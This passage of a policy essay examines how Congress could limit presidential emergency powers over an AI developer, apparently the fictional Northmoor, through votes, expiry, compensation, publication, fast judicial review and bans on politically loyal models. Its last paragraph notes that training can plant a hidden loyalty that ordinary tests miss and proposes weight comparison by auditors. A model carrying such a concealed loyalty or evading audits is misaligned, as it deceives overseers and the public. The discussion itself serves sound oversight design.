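Such a vote mainly reduces the danger that a president keeps control of a developer without wider consent, though perhaps not by much. The Federation of American Scientists (2019) reported that the Congressional Budget Office expected Congress to approve most declarations under a similar bill, though they might be fewer or shorter. Lawmakers are also less careful in the first days of a crisis. Three days after the September 11 attacks, Congress authorised military force with a single vote against, and presidents relied on that authority for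 two decades. It would be useful to add a second vote after six months.

*Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) examined 853 emergency declarations and classed 115 as unlawful. Declarations were more likely to be unconstitutional where a second chamber had to approve them. This may only be because additional requirements give a government more ways to break the law. But it also suggests that some leaders will skip a required vote, so a court has to be able to enforce the requirement.

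The bill leaves a large gap for AI because it covers only powers that depend on a declared national emergency, and most Title I powers do not. The president could still send Northmoor a rated order, or attach conditions to an allocation of its services, without a vote in Congress. H.R. 7688 would close the gap only for control of a whole civilian market in some material. To cover the orders that matter most, Congress would have to require a vote on specific acts, such as copying weights or removing a developer's usage restrictions, whether or not they rely on a declared emergency.

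Thirty days is also a long time when officials could copy a leading model in less than an hour. A competing House bill, reproduced by congress.wiki, would allow even longer because it counts 20 days when each chamber is in session. If the House met three days a week, that would take almost seven weeks, and a summer recess could double it. In South Korea in 2024, lawmakers voted to end martial law less than three hours after the president declared it.

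Holding a vote has drawbacks in a real crisis. Congress might be scattered or under attack, and an enemy could learn from a public debate what the government lacks. The ARTICLE ONE Act addresses the first problem by starting the 30 days only when Congress can meet. Congress could largely avoid the second by debating in a closed session.

Automatic expiry is meant to end emergencies that would otherwise outlast their causes. The annual deadline in present law has not done this, because a president can renew an emergency with a notice. An expiry date works better if renewal needs a vote, and better still if the government loses access to the model that day. The ARTICLE ONE Act would end contracts made under the emergency powers, but the Pentagon would still have a copy of Northmoor's weights. If the Pentagon used the model on Northmoor's servers instead, the company could cut off access when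 the emergency expired. The government might then lose the model in the middle of an attack, or an enemy might wait for the expiry date to attack. Allowing a short extension with a judge's approval would reduce both risks.

### Payment and publication

Compensation protects investors and makes the government consider whether it really needs what it takes. It hardly slows an emergency response, because payment can come later. But it does nothing to prevent political misuse, because a president who wants a model to watch opponents will not be deterred by taxpayers owing Northmoor $400 million.

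Compensation could be a stronger check on the executive if Congress had to approve the money. A standing federal fund pays most court judgments against the government without a new vote in Congress. A law could require a separate appropriation before the government kept a developer's model weights for longer than, say, 90 days. The developer would bear the risk that Congress refused to pay, so the law should also require the government to give up its copies if that happened.

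Publishing orders reduces the dangers that come from secrecy, such as an invented reason or a favour to a rival. It would also help third parties like the bank in the earlier example, which lost chips to an order addressed to its cloud company. But publication has a bigger drawback than payment does, because it can reveal sensitive information. If the Pentagon publishes an order to search a particular power grid's software for flaws, it tells attackers where to look. It could instead publish the legal basis, the company's name and the degree of compulsion at once, give the details to congressional committees, and release the rest after a fixed time. If even the company's name would be sensitive, a judge could allow a delay.

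### Fast review by a judge

Judicial review is the only one of these limits that can stop an unlawful order before it does lasting harm, and only if it is quick. Congress could let the government use a model but not copy it by default, so that the weights stayed on the developer's servers until a judge ruled, within a deadline of 48 hours. The government would lose little in most emergencies, but it would lose more if the developer's data centre was under attack or if officials suspected the company's staff. The law would need an exception for those cases.

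Diamond wants judges to take a "harder look" when a president has a record of doubtful emergencies. They could hear witnesses, let the other side demand documents, and examine whether the stated reason is the real one. That would be a good defence against a pretext, but it would take longer than 48 hours. A court could quickly decide whether any law allows the order, then examine the motive later while the weights stay where they are. Some judges would still defer to the military, whatever the statute said.

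### The model's politics

A narrower limit would bar the government from using an emergency order to dictate what a model says about parties, candidates or officials, or to make it loyal to a person. This would target the worst outcome in the research on coups. Of the possible limits, it would also interfere least with the response to a real crisis, since work such as restoring power to two states does not require a model to favor the president.

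Political behaviour is hard to define. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that meet a standard of "ideological neutrality". He said this would keep politics out of models, but a developer could see it as an official telling it which opinions are neutral. Cases would be harder in wartime, when the government might want a model to write messages that undermine an enemy's propaganda, because the same skill works on voters at home. Some people see a refusal to help with mass surveillance as a safety feature, while others see it as a political position.

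Congress could avoid part of the problem by listing things that no order may require, such as ranking Americans by their political views, hiding instructions from auditors, or obeying a named official over the law. Auditors would have to check for violations, but training can give a model a hidden loyalty that ordinary tests miss. The best chance of finding one is probably to compare the model before and after the government's changes. Auditors would need the original weights to do this, which is a good reason to make officials leave a sealed copy with a court before they change anything.
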